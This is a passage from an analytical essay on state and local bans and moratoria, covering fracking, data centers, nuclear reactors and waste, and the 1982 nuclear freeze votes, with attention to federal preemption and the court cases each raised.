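Federal law could have regulated fracking through the Safe Drinking Water Act, which controls the injection of fluids underground. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that fracking coal seams in Alabama counted as underground injection under that act. The industry feared that the ruling would spread, and in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Congress excluded fracking fluids from the definition of underground injection, unless they contain diesel fuel.

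The 2005 exemption removed a possible federal minimum standard and put nothing in its place. It does not bar states from acting, and federal law has no general permit program for wells on private land that a state ban might conflict with. The exemption freed drillers from federal rules but left them without a federal rule to cite against Vermont's ban. At the time, this looked good for the industry because the states that mattered to it had friendly regulators.

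The industry's allies in Congress then spent years defending state control. When the Interior Department issued fracking rules for federal land in 2015, several states and industry groups sued. A federal judge in Wyoming struck down the rules, relying partly on the 2005 act, but an appeals court later set that decision aside because the department was withdrawing the rules. Politicians who had argued that states should regulate fracking could not easily ask Congress to override New York's ban.

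That position outlasted the change of government in 2025. The Protecting American Energy Production Act, which the House passed 226 to 188 in February 2025, would stop a president from imposing a fracking moratorium without Congress's approval. Although the bill is meant to protect fracking, it also declares that states should keep the main responsibility for regulating fracking on state and private land, which is the principle behind the state bans.

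Gas producers also had little commercial reason to seek defensive preemption, because Pennsylvania gas can be sold in New York whether or not New York allows fracking.

President Trump's executive order of 8 April 2025, *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach*, told the attorney general to identify state laws that burden the development or use of domestic energy and to act against those that are unlawful. Its wording is broad enough to cover a fracking ban, but its examples were laws on carbon emissions and climate costs. Within about three weeks, the Justice Department had sued four states. It sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies over climate damage. It sued New York and Vermont over their "climate superfund" laws, which charge fossil fuel companies for the harm done by their past emissions.

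The federal government sued New York and Vermont over their climate superfund laws but left their fracking bans out of its complaints. The American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already sued over Vermont's superfund law seven months after it was enacted. New York's law is meant to collect $75 billion over 25 years, mostly from companies based outside the state. The same legislatures passed the fracking bans, which express much the same opinion of the oil industry, but a ban's costs fall mostly on the state that passes it.

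The Trump administration did, however, press New York to accept interstate gas pipelines that the state had resisted. Federal law gives the national government authority to approve such pipelines, and New England's utilities, among others, wanted the gas.

### City bans and the states that overrode them

Denton, Texas, had more than 270 gas wells inside its limits when residents voted on a fracking ban on 4 November 2014. About 59 percent supported it. The Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's land office sued the next day. Before the courts ruled, the legislature passed House Bill 40, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 18 May 2015. HB 40 reserves the regulation of oil and gas operations to the state. Cities can still regulate some aboveground matters, such as noise, traffic and setbacks, but only if their rules are "commercially reasonable" and do not effectively prohibit drilling.

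A company was fracking in Denton again within weeks, and in June the city council repealed the ban. Oklahoma had passed a similar law at the end of May, so even towns that had never voted on fracking lost the power to ban it. States would have feared the same kind of blanket limit from Congress.

Voters in Longmont, Colorado, added a fracking ban to the city charter in 2012, and the state's oil and gas association sued. In May 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court held that state law preempted the ban because the ban materially impeded the state's interest in the efficient development of oil and gas. On the same day, the court struck down a five-year fracking moratorium in Fort Collins.

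After Democrats won full control of the state government, they partly reversed that result with a 2019 law, Senate Bill 181. It required the state regulator to protect health and the environment rather than foster the industry, and gave local governments power over where wells go. It did not let cities ban drilling, and a district judge held in 2020 that it had not revived Longmont's charter provision.

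New York, unlike some other states, sided with towns over drillers. In June 2014 its highest court held that Dryden and Middlefield could use zoning to ban drilling, because the state's oil and gas law governed how companies drilled, not where towns allowed industry. Mora County, New Mexico, overreached with a 2013 ordinance that banned oil and gas extraction and purported to strip corporations of constitutional rights. A federal judge struck it down in 2015 at the request of a Shell subsidiary that held leases there.

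Cities lose these fights more often than states because a city gets its powers from the state and has no legal protection against the state legislature. States are protected from Congress by the anti-commandeering rule. Denton's ban also affected many wells, and a state with that many wells would be much less likely to pass a ban.

### Whether the bans spread or changed minds

Five statewide bans are too few to test statistically whether one state copied another. The order in which the states acted is consistent with copying, but also with the simpler explanation that the same environmental groups ran similar campaigns in several Democratic states and won where there was little oil or gas to drill.

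Researchers have more evidence from towns than from states. Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, studied the effect of *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary about fracking. Local screenings led to more organized opposition, which made towns in the Marcellus states more likely to pass a moratorium. Dokshin (2016), in *Whose Backyard and What's at Issue?*, followed town ordinances in New York from 2010 to 2013. The earliest opposition came from places that were close to proposed drilling and had no experience of the industry. Once fracking had become a national issue, political ideology mattered more, and bans appeared in towns where drilling was unlikely.

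Dokshin's later towns passed symbolic laws in the sense used here. They seem to have been responding to a national argument rather than starting one. The film is also a rival explanation for any pattern that looks like one town copying its neighbor, since neighboring towns probably had access to the same screenings and organizers.

National opinion turned against fracking after New York announced its ban. Gallup found Americans split 40 to 40 in March 2015, and 51 to 36 against a year later. But gasoline was cheap by then, and support fell most among Republicans, who were unlikely to be swayed by Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor. The poll can't separate the ban's effect from that of gasoline prices because it didn't compare people who knew of the ban with people who did not.

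Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, proposed a nationwide ban in 2020, and fracking became an issue in that year's presidential campaign. Eight years of state bans had made the idea familiar, but supporting it was still risky for a national candidate. Joe Biden, the eventual Democratic nominee, refused to support a ban, partly because Pennsylvania could decide the election.

### A ban in a state constitution

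Victoria, in southeastern Australia, went further than any American state. It imposed a moratorium on fracking in 2012 and, after a parliamentary inquiry and a long campaign by farmers, banned it by statute in 2017. In 2021 the state parliament wrote the ban into Victoria's constitution, along with a ban on extracting gas from coal seams. A later parliament would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to repeal either ban.

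Victoria gave up little of its known gas by banning fracking. Most of its production came from conventional offshore fields, and it had no proven coal-seam gas reserves onshore. In the same period, the state reopened its land to conventional gas exploration, which doesn't need fracking.

The fracking ban's constitutional protection may be weaker than it looks. Under the Australia Act 1986, a state parliament can require future parliaments to follow a special procedure when passing laws about the parliament's own "constitution, powers or procedure." A fracking ban is not obviously such a law, so a future parliament might be able to repeal it by an ordinary majority and survive a court challenge. If so, the entrenchment protects the ban mainly by making repeal politically embarrassing. That may be enough, since a government that wanted to allow fracking would first have to explain why it was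 overriding the constitution.

Federal ministers in Canberra complained that Victoria was keeping gas in the ground while prices rose. The Australian constitution gives the national parliament wide power over corporations, which it might have used to override the ban. The federal government used money and persuasion instead, and Victoria kept its ban. In 2020 the federal government signed an energy agreement with neighboring New South Wales that tied about A$2 billion in joint funding partly to a target for new gas supply.

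### Moratoria on data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers. Much of the computing used to train and run AI systems happens in the largest ones, which the industry calls hyperscale. Developers measure data centers by electrical demand, and a 50-megawatt center uses roughly as much power as a small city. Of all state laws affecting AI, a ban on building data centers is the most like a fracking ban, because it applies only to land inside the state.

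Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium on large new data centers in April 2026. LD 307 would have barred new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, wanted to give officials time to write policy before large numbers of data centers arrived. The House passed the bill by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026).

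The bill had several features of a symbolic law. AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026) noted that Maine was not a usual destination for data centers, although a couple of proposals had provoked intense local opposition. TechInsights' *The Maine Event* (2026), an analysis for the industry, expected the bill to have little effect on national data center growth and focused more on the precedent.

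Maine Governor Janet Mills accepted the idea of a data center moratorium but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project that would reuse an existing industrial site. Her reason was the jobs tied to the project, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium, which Governor Phil Scott vetoed because he considered existing rules adequate. Attempts to override both vetoes failed, according to ION Analytics, which counted at least 14 states where lawmakers had tried and failed to enact a moratorium by early summer. Vermont had no comparable drilling project when it banned fracking in 2012. A single developer offering jobs can be enough to stop a law that would otherwise cost the state nothing.

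New York's legislature passed a broader bill on 4 June 2026. The Responsible Data Center Development Act, A 11560, would stop new state permits for one year for data centers above 20 megawatts. Existing approvals could be renewed, and projects already under construction could continue. During the pause, the state would study the industry's energy and water use. Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, explained the size threshold in a statement on the New York State Senate website, arguing that most data centers do not strain the grid as the largest do.

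Most of the act would outlast the pause. It would create new electricity and water rate classes for data centers and require a local public hearing before any future permit. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* also lists prevailing wages, American iron and steel, and a host-community benefits program that each new large center must fund. The act passed both chambers by large majorities, though reported counts differ slightly. ION Analytics reports 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, while Enterprise DNA's *New York Passes AI Data Center Ban and Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports 43 to 17 and 103 to 38.

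Governor Kathy Hochul had said that municipalities should make such decisions, but after talks with the legislature she signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July, which made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. The order is narrower than the bill. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that it pauses only discretionary permits from the state's environmental department, for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. It does not affect local permits, and applications that the department had already judged complete can proceed.

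On 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul's desk and that Gonzalez and other supporters were rallying for her signature. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. She could also sign the bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, a common practice in New York that MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes.

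Both measures are more than symbolic. New York had four hyperscale data centers operating and applications pending for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Requests to connect data centers to the state's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, about eighteen times the 657 megawatts operating in the whole New York–New Jersey market at the end of 2025. Developers often file requests for projects they never build, however. New York is still a small market compared with Virginia, which had 11,275 megawatts.

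Hochul's order puts permits on hold until the state completes a generic environmental impact statement, the same kind of document that Paterson ordered on fracking in 2008. Hochul promised a pause of up to one year. The fracking review took nearly seven years, until the final findings in 2015, and ended in a ban.

Oregon, which had a much larger data-center industry, followed in the fall. On 8 September Governor Tina Kotek halted data-center deals on state property until July 2027 (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). A month later she told environmental regulators to stop approving air and water permits for data centers for the same period. In mid-October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium in the country's largest data-center market, but the proposal was far from becoming law.

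Supporters had predicted this kind of spread. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution called New York a "trendsetter state" when Hochul signed. But public opinion had turned against data centers before New York acted. A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed data centers in their own area, including more than 60 percent of Republicans. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), most people had no view a year earlier, and those who did were evenly divided. The governors of New York and Oregon may both have been responding to the same polls. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that in August other governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York, even though most states by then had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

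Most of the lawmaking has been local. More than 25 New Jersey towns had banned data centers by August (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). One was Andover, where officials had planned to rezone land for a data center until residents shouted them down at meetings. According to a count by the elections site Ballotpedia, reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026), voters around the country took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

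### The federal response, and how far land-use power goes

President Trump condemned New York's pause the day after Hochul signed it and accused her of acting for political reasons. In a post on 31 August he called data centers the "Golden Goose" and wrote that communities refusing them would end up "backwards and poor." He also tried to address concerns about electricity bills through his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep the cost of powering data centers off household bills. Technology companies first signed the pledge in March, and in July *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported that he was expected to announce 23 governors as signers.

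That is a mild response from an administration that was threatening states over other AI laws. Executive Order 14365 calls for federal legislation to preempt state AI laws, but tells the drafters not to propose preempting lawful state rules on data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Opposition to data centers is strong among Republican voters too, and a president who overrode their town councils would lose support in his own party.

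A data-center moratorium at first seems as legally secure as a fracking ban. No federal statute governs where data centers may be built, so a state moratorium has no such statute to conflict with. A pause that treats local and outside developers alike should survive a dormant commerce clause challenge. Regulating land use is also among the oldest state powers, and the presumption against preemption is strongest in such areas.

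Congress does not have to follow tradition, though. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which left fracking to the states, also gave a federal commission exclusive authority to approve the siting of liquefied natural gas terminals. Congress evidently cared more about facilities that connect the country to world markets than about wells. Reason points to a closer precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning power over cell towers. Under that act, a town may still decide where a tower goes, but it may not effectively prohibit wireless service or refuse a tower because of radio emissions if the tower meets federal standards. Congress could write a similar rule for data centers, and the national security argument for doing so is stronger than it ever was for shale gas in Vermont.

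The federal government can also get around a state moratorium. Trump's July 2025 order on data-center permitting offered sites on federal land, where state zoning has much less force. But a data center still needs electricity, and the state regulates local utilities.

The newer pauses on data centers are more exposed to federal intervention than the fracking bans because they rely on environmental permits. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026) describes Oregon's order as covering both state and federal air and water permits. States issue many of the federal permits on the federal government's behalf, and data centers often need air permits for their generators or gas turbines. The Clean Air Act requires a decision on a major new source of pollution within a year of a complete application. Oregon's pause of about nine months may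 fit within that limit, but a three-year pause would be hard to reconcile with it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency could also threaten to take back a state's permit program. It had no such leverage over Vermont's fracking ban, which did not use a federal program.

Oregon's pause reverses the conflict in Denton, with the state restricting an industry that a town wants. Umatilla, a small town with more than 20 data centers operating or under development, roughly a fifth of the state's sector, wants to keep adding them. In October its city council declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue it expected to lose and authorized the city manager to pursue legal remedies against the state, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Like Denton, Umatilla is in a weak position because its power over land comes from the state it wants to resist. Elsewhere,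 towns with bans have been safer than Denton was, for political reasons. According to Reason's article, states are unlikely to protect data centers with laws like HB 40 because governors have joined the crackdown.

Developers have therefore gone to court over projects that already had approval. In November about 80 percent of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, sued in federal court on 12 November. It argued that it had a vested right to finish because it held valid permits and had spent more than $42 million in reliance on them. On the same day, the planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided such a dispute by approving a data center under the zoning rules in force when the developer applied. A vested right protects only the builder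 who holds it, so even if Prologis wins, Trenton could keep its limit for later applicants.

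## State limits on nuclear power and nuclear waste

Congress left fracking almost entirely to the states, so a state can ban it without breaking federal rules. States have much less power over nuclear reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, private companies may own reactors, but a federal agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses them and decides what is safe. Courts will therefore strike down a state ban on reactors that is based on safety. Fourteen states have still restricted new reactors, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026), and many of them relied on an economic argument that California developed in the 1970s.

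### California's waste condition

A reactor's fuel rods wear out after four to six years and come out hot and intensely radioactive. In the 1970s, as now, the United States had no permanent place to put them. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that a federally approved means of permanent disposal existed. Neither the state nor a utility could meet that condition alone, so the ban would last until the federal government solved the waste problem. Legislators passed the ban shortly before a public vote on Proposition 15, a much stricter ballot measure, which lost by about two to one.

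The law had some practical effect at first. A San Diego utility dropped its plans for a desert plant called Sundesert in 1978. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. Illinois passed its moratorium in the late 1980s and Minnesota in 1994, so neither state had new orders to block at the time.

Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern California, sued over the state's moratorium and lost unanimously in the Supreme Court in 1983. Tarlock (1983) reported in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that the result surprised many observers, since the Court sided with federal regulators in two other nuclear cases that term. As the Second Circuit explained in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Court held that the NRC has complete control of radiation safety, while states keep their traditional authority over whether they need more power,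 what kind of plant should supply it, and what customers pay. The Atomic Energy Act also preserves state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards," so a law's purpose can decide whether it survives. A moratorium grounded in safety would be preempted, so the Court had to find another reason for California's.

The Supreme Court found a non-safety rationale for California's law in a legislative committee's report. Reactors kept producing waste while storage space was limited, and the committee warned of a "clog" in the fuel cycle that could bring unpredictable costs or force plants to shut down. At the time, local utilities generally owned the plants and passed their costs on to customers who had no other supplier. The law also required only that a disposal method exist, and left the NRC to judge whether the method was good enough.

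The utilities also argued that Congress had wanted to promote nuclear power. The Court replied that Congress had not wanted to do so at all costs and had left states free to stop it for economic reasons. Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which committed the federal government to building a waste repository. The justices thought the law might persuade states to lift their moratoria, but saw no sign that Congress had meant to make that decision for them.

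The economic reason was hard to separate from the safety concern, since nuclear waste is expensive mainly because it is dangerous. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have avoided the problem by letting states refuse new reactors even over safety fears. The majority kept the distinction but did not closely examine California's motives, remarking that such inquiry was "often an unsatisfactory venture," so after 1983 any legislature that wanted a moratorium knew to give an economic reason.

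### The Vermont Yankee tapes

Vermont's legislators knew the 1983 ruling well, and a court later counted that knowledge against them. Entergy, a Louisiana company, bought the Vermont Yankee plant in 2002, when its federal license ran until March 2012. Act 74 of 2005 barred Entergy from storing spent fuel from operation after that date unless the legislature voted to allow it. In January 2006 Entergy asked the NRC to extend the license by twenty years. A week later the legislature took up what became Act 160, which barred the plant from running past 2012 without the legislature's explicit approval. Legislators could then close the plant by not voting, and no court can review a failure to vote.

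In 2010, soon after Entergy disclosed a leak of radioactive tritium, the state Senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant keep operating. The Senate's leader was Peter Shumlin, who signed the fracking ban as governor two years later. The NRC renewed the license anyway in March 2011, and Entergy sued the next month.

The text of Act 160 focused on economics, directing legislators to weigh the need for power, the cost of storing waste and the alternatives. The appeals court looked beyond the text, reasoning that a legislature could otherwise escape federal law by publishing a suitable explanation. It found that the economic explanation did not match the plant's circumstances. Vermont Yankee sold its power on the open wholesale market and supplied only about a third of what Vermont used, so the state's utilities could buy elsewhere if its prices rose. Vermont had also recently allowed its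 utilities to buy power from a nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

Recordings of committee meetings hurt Vermont's case more. The committees keep few transcripts, but the trial judge had reviewed many hours of audiotape. When told that safety was off limits, the chair of a Senate committee answered, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." A member worried that the courts would overturn the work because it was about safety, and added, "That's all it's going to be based on." Officials advised members to call their concerns economic or aesthetic. The court saw this as a sustained effort to disguise the laws' purpose and held both preempted. Judge Susan Carney agreed only "reluctantly," doubting that Congress had intended such a result, according to VermontBiz's *State loses appeal on right to close Vermont Yankee*.

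Two weeks after the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the plant for economic reasons, chiefly cheap natural gas, much of it from shale in other states. Vermont Yankee shut down at the end of 2014.

### Virginia's uranium and the split over motive

Virginia has the largest known uranium deposit in the country, about 119 million pounds of ore under Coles Hill. The state put a moratorium on uranium mining in the early 1980s and never lifted it. A company that wanted to mine there argued that the ban was really about the later steps, when a mill extracts the uranium and leaves radioactive debris known as tailings. The NRC regulates the safety of those steps, but no federal agency regulates conventional uranium mining on private land.

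At that stage of the case, Virginia did not dispute the company's account of why the state had passed the ban. It argued that the ban would stand even if the legislature had written its disagreement with the NRC's safety rules into the statute. The Supreme Court ruled for Virginia 6 to 3 in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but the justices divided three ways on whether motive mattered.

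Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two others, thought judges should generally ask what a state did rather than why. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia’s moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* quotes his warning that searching for motives pushes legislatures to "secrecy and subterfuge." He also pointed out that, if motives mattered, courts could uphold one state's ban and strike down an identical ban in another. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also joined by two others, thought motive does matter when a state regulates something the NRC also regulates, as in the California case, but that mining falls outside the NRC's authority.

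The Supreme Court's three dissenters, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the ban should be struck down unless Virginia could offer a reason other than safety. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, a state could defeat federal safety policy as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the statute. Roberts fairly describes what a rule that looked only at the statute's text would allow. Gorsuch's complaint is equally fair about Vermont, where legislators responded to the motive test by hiding their concern about radiation rather than dropping it.

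The motive test still applies to reactors and their waste. Six of the nine justices endorsed it for activities the NRC regulates, and Gorsuch distinguished the California case without overruling it. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a 2023 New York law that barred the owner of the closed Indian Point plant from releasing radioactive wastewater into the Hudson River. New York had defended the law as a way to protect the river towns' economy.

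This creates a problem for states that want a nuclear law to influence opinion. The expressive theories assume that a law does so by making the state's view plain. If a legislature writes that reactors are unsafe, it gives the industry its best evidence for a preemption challenge. If it cites storage costs instead, the law may survive, but residents learn little from it about what their neighbors fear. A nonbinding resolution can be as blunt as its sponsors like because it regulates nobody.

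### A ballot measure and three governors

Low-level waste is mildly radioactive refuse from power plants, hospitals and laboratories, such as filters, gloves, rags and tools. Six commercial sites had licenses to bury it in 1975, but by 1980 only three remained, in Washington, Nevada and South Carolina, according to *The Problem of Disposing of Nuclear Low-Level Waste* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. People in those states thought they were taking everyone else's garbage. Washington's voters and the three states' governors both tried to change this, with very different results.

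Washington's Initiative 383 won about 75 percent of the vote in November 1980 (Ballotpedia, *Washington 1980 ballot measures*). It would have barred nearly all radioactive waste from other states, except medical waste, starting in July 1981. The initiative's findings began with the dangers of radiation and also declared that federalism does not require one state to sacrifice its people's health for "the convenience of other states or nations" (Washington State Legislature, *2013 Revised Code of Washington*, 2013). The day after the vote, NRC official Kerr (1980) noted in *Daily Report* that Washington's own regulators expected a constitutional challenge.

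The site's operator, other users and the federal government sued. A federal judge struck the initiative down five days before the ban was due to begin, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Washington State Building and Construction Trades Council, AFL-CIO v. Spellman* (1982). The burial ground at Richland, on land the state leased from the federal government, was taking about 40 percent of the country's low-level waste, and about 95 percent of that came from other states. An agreement with federal regulators let Washington license users and inspect shipments, but Congress had never authorized the state to close its borders to waste. The initiative also discriminated against out-of-state waste, and Washington could not explain why its own waste was safer.

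Washington also argued that it was acting like a business choosing its customers, which the commerce clause allows a state to do. The judges rejected this argument partly because the voter-approved initiative carried criminal penalties and partly because its stated purpose was public safety rather than economics.

In 2004 nearly 70 percent of Washington voters approved another measure against waste imports, this one aimed at the federal nuclear reservation at Hanford. The courts struck that down too (Environmental Protection, *Feds Retain Authority over Nuclear Waste*, 2008). The 1980 ban remains in the state code (Washington State Legislature, *Storage of radioactive waste from outside the state prohibited*, 1981), although it has been unenforceable for more than forty years.

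The governors had acted first. In July 1979 Dixy Lee Ray of Washington, Robert List of Nevada and Richard Riley of South Carolina wrote jointly to federal regulators about the transport and burial of low-level waste. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) called their letter "a needed action." That fall Ray and List closed their sites to further shipments, and Riley ordered the South Carolina site to halve its intake. They complained of sloppy packaging, with as many as 63 violations in three months at the South Carolina site alone, according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Nuclear Waste* (1980). The closures were temporary, but the federal auditors saw an implied threat that the three states might shut their sites permanently.

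The National Governors Association then pressed for a federal bill, as EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Addresses "Low-Level" Nuclear Waste* recounts, and in December 1980 Congress passed the Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Act. The act encouraged states to form agreements called compacts and build shared regional sites. Once Congress approves a compact, its members may refuse waste from outside the compact. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Act* notes that Congress may withdraw its consent every five years.

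The governors succeeded because hospitals, universities and utilities across the country immediately had fewer places to send their waste, and could complain to their own members of Congress. Their legal position was also stronger, because states had the power to enforce packaging rules, and closing a site to everyone did not discriminate against out-of-state waste. Other governors could support the request, since a law that shared the burden would also protect their states from a sudden closure. The governors asked Congress for a power that only Congress could grant, while Initiative 383 claimed that power for Washington without its approval.

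The initiative may still have helped. The Ninth Circuit noted that Congress knew about the vote when it passed the act about seven weeks later. But the closures had come a year earlier and the governors were already lobbying, so the vote probably added pressure for a bill that was already advancing.

Washington State eventually got most of what its voters wanted. Congress approved the state's compact with neighboring states in 1985, and by 1999 the Richland site served only 11 states, according to GAO's *Low-Level Radioactive Wastes* (1999). Nevada's governor closed that state's site permanently at the end of 1992.

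The act worked much less well as national policy. Congress found it much easier to let states refuse waste than to make any state accept it. In 1985 it used the ownership requirement to try to force states to act, but the Supreme Court struck that requirement down in its 1992 commandeering decision. By the end of 1998 states had spent almost $600 million trying to develop about ten new sites, and none had opened. One compact site opened in 2012, in Andrews County, Texas.

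States can sometimes exclude waste without the legal right to do so. In 1995 South Carolina barred North Carolina's waste from its site, saying North Carolina was not doing enough to build its own. South Carolina officials acknowledged to auditors that the ban probably interfered improperly with interstate commerce, but nobody had challenged it in court.

### Bans on storing spent fuel

Federal control is much tighter over spent reactor fuel than over low-level waste such as contaminated gloves and rags. In the late 1990s, a group of utilities planned to store spent fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah, with the tribe's agreement. Utah responded with laws meant to make the project unworkable. The laws restricted the county's ability to provide services such as fire protection, and made stockholders in a company storing the fuel liable for its debts. A federal appeals court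 struck these laws down in 2004.

Utah's laws had lost in court, but the state's political influence in Washington still stopped the project. Utah's members of Congress got a wilderness area created across the planned rail route, and in 2006 the Interior Department refused the approvals the project needed.

Texas and New Mexico have passed more recent bans, both aimed at private companies that wanted to store spent fuel from around the country until a permanent repository exists. Texas passed its ban in September 2021, and days later the NRC licensed a storage site in Andrews County. Texas challenged the license and won in a federal appeals court, which held that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from reactors. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed, 6 to 3. The majority held that Texas could not bring the challenge because it had not been a party to the licensing proceeding.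 It did not decide whether the NRC had the power to issue the license.

New Mexico's 2023 law requires the state's consent and a working permanent repository before anyone may store spent nuclear fuel there. Two months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Holtec to build a storage site in the state. Holtec abandoned the project in 2025, blaming the state's opposition.

Both bans would be hard to defend under the 1983 ruling, because the NRC licenses spent fuel storage and the obvious reason for a state to refuse it is fear of radiation. But a storage company also needs local permits, roads and decades of tolerable relations with the state, which a court order would not provide. Even a ban that courts would probably strike down can therefore lead investors to build elsewhere.

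### Why states are lifting their moratoria

Congress never overrode the state moratoria on new reactors. Utilities were not ordering reactors, so the industry had little reason to spend money seeking a federal override, and the moratoria stayed in place for decades with little harm to anyone.

That began to change in 2016, when Wisconsin became the first state to repeal its moratorium. The Department of Energy lists Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021) and West Virginia (2022) next. Illinois ended its remaining ban, on large reactors, with a law that Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 8 January 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026). New Jersey followed in April, bringing the total to six full repeals among the original fourteen.

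Some states have only loosened their rules. *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) reported that Connecticut had eased its restrictions for small reactors and that Rhode Island had let its utilities buy nuclear power from neighboring states. According to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, eight states still had long-standing moratoria in the spring of 2026: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Their terms vary widely. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* explains that Vermont requires a vote of the legislature, while Oregon requires both a federal repository and a statewide referendum.

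Several of the eight states were reconsidering their limits. California legislators had a bill before them to exempt advanced reactors, and Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont were weighing repeal. In Hawaii, by contrast, a state study concluded in December 2025 that the moratorium should stay.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors new reactors, attributes the repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and hopes for new industry. Part of that demand comes from data centers, which some states are trying to keep out. Public worry about waste may also have faded, although the federal government abandoned its planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and has not chosen another site. The states that lifted their moratoriums did so without a permanent repository.

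New Jersey's repeal shows how a state can get around this. Its 1970s restriction required a disposal method approved by the NRC, which no builder could provide. According to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), the new law lets the state approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with NRC rules. Existing plants already store their waste under such rules. New Jersey's reactors supply about 40 percent of its electricity, according to Canary Media's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*, so the state had long depended heavily on nuclear power despite the old restriction.

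The repeals suggest that the waste condition mattered to many states mainly while they gave up little by keeping it. Once companies and governors wanted new reactors, the case for repeal rested on the same economic reasoning that had saved California's law in 1983.

New York may move in the other direction. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul raised the state's target for new nuclear capacity from 1 gigawatt to 5. Kevin Parker, who chairs the state Senate's energy committee, responded with plans for a two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. If it passes, its sponsors will need to justify it on grounds other than radiation safety.

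## State and city measures on nuclear weapons, apartheid and Burma

States can use their authority over electricity to keep out reactors, but they have much less authority over defense and foreign policy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and raise armies, and it forbids states to make treaties. Hundreds of states, cities and counties have taken positions on foreign policy anyway. Many only told Washington their views. Others tried to regulate activity within their borders or changed how they spent and invested public money, and a few of those measures were challenged in federal court.

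### The nuclear freeze votes of 1982

In the early 1980s a large protest movement called for a "freeze," in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with each side able to check on the other. Organizers started with local votes in New England, and in September 1982 Wisconsin became the first state to vote on the idea. About 76 percent voted in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*.

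Nine more states voted on freeze measures that November. The measures passed in eight of them, the District of Columbia, and 29 cities and counties, by an average of about 60 percent to 40 (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). Support was 66 percent in New Jersey and 52 percent in California. Arizona was the only state to vote no, with 45 percent in favor.

None of these measures affected any weapons. California's required the governor to write to federal officials. Massachusetts voters asked a state official to tell the federal government that they wanted a "mutual nuclear weapons moratorium and reduction, with appropriate verification." New Jersey's question, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, also proposed using the savings for "human needs and tax reduction." These proposals were easy to support. President Reagan also said he wanted verifiable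 reductions, and he objected mainly that stopping first would lock in a Soviet advantage.

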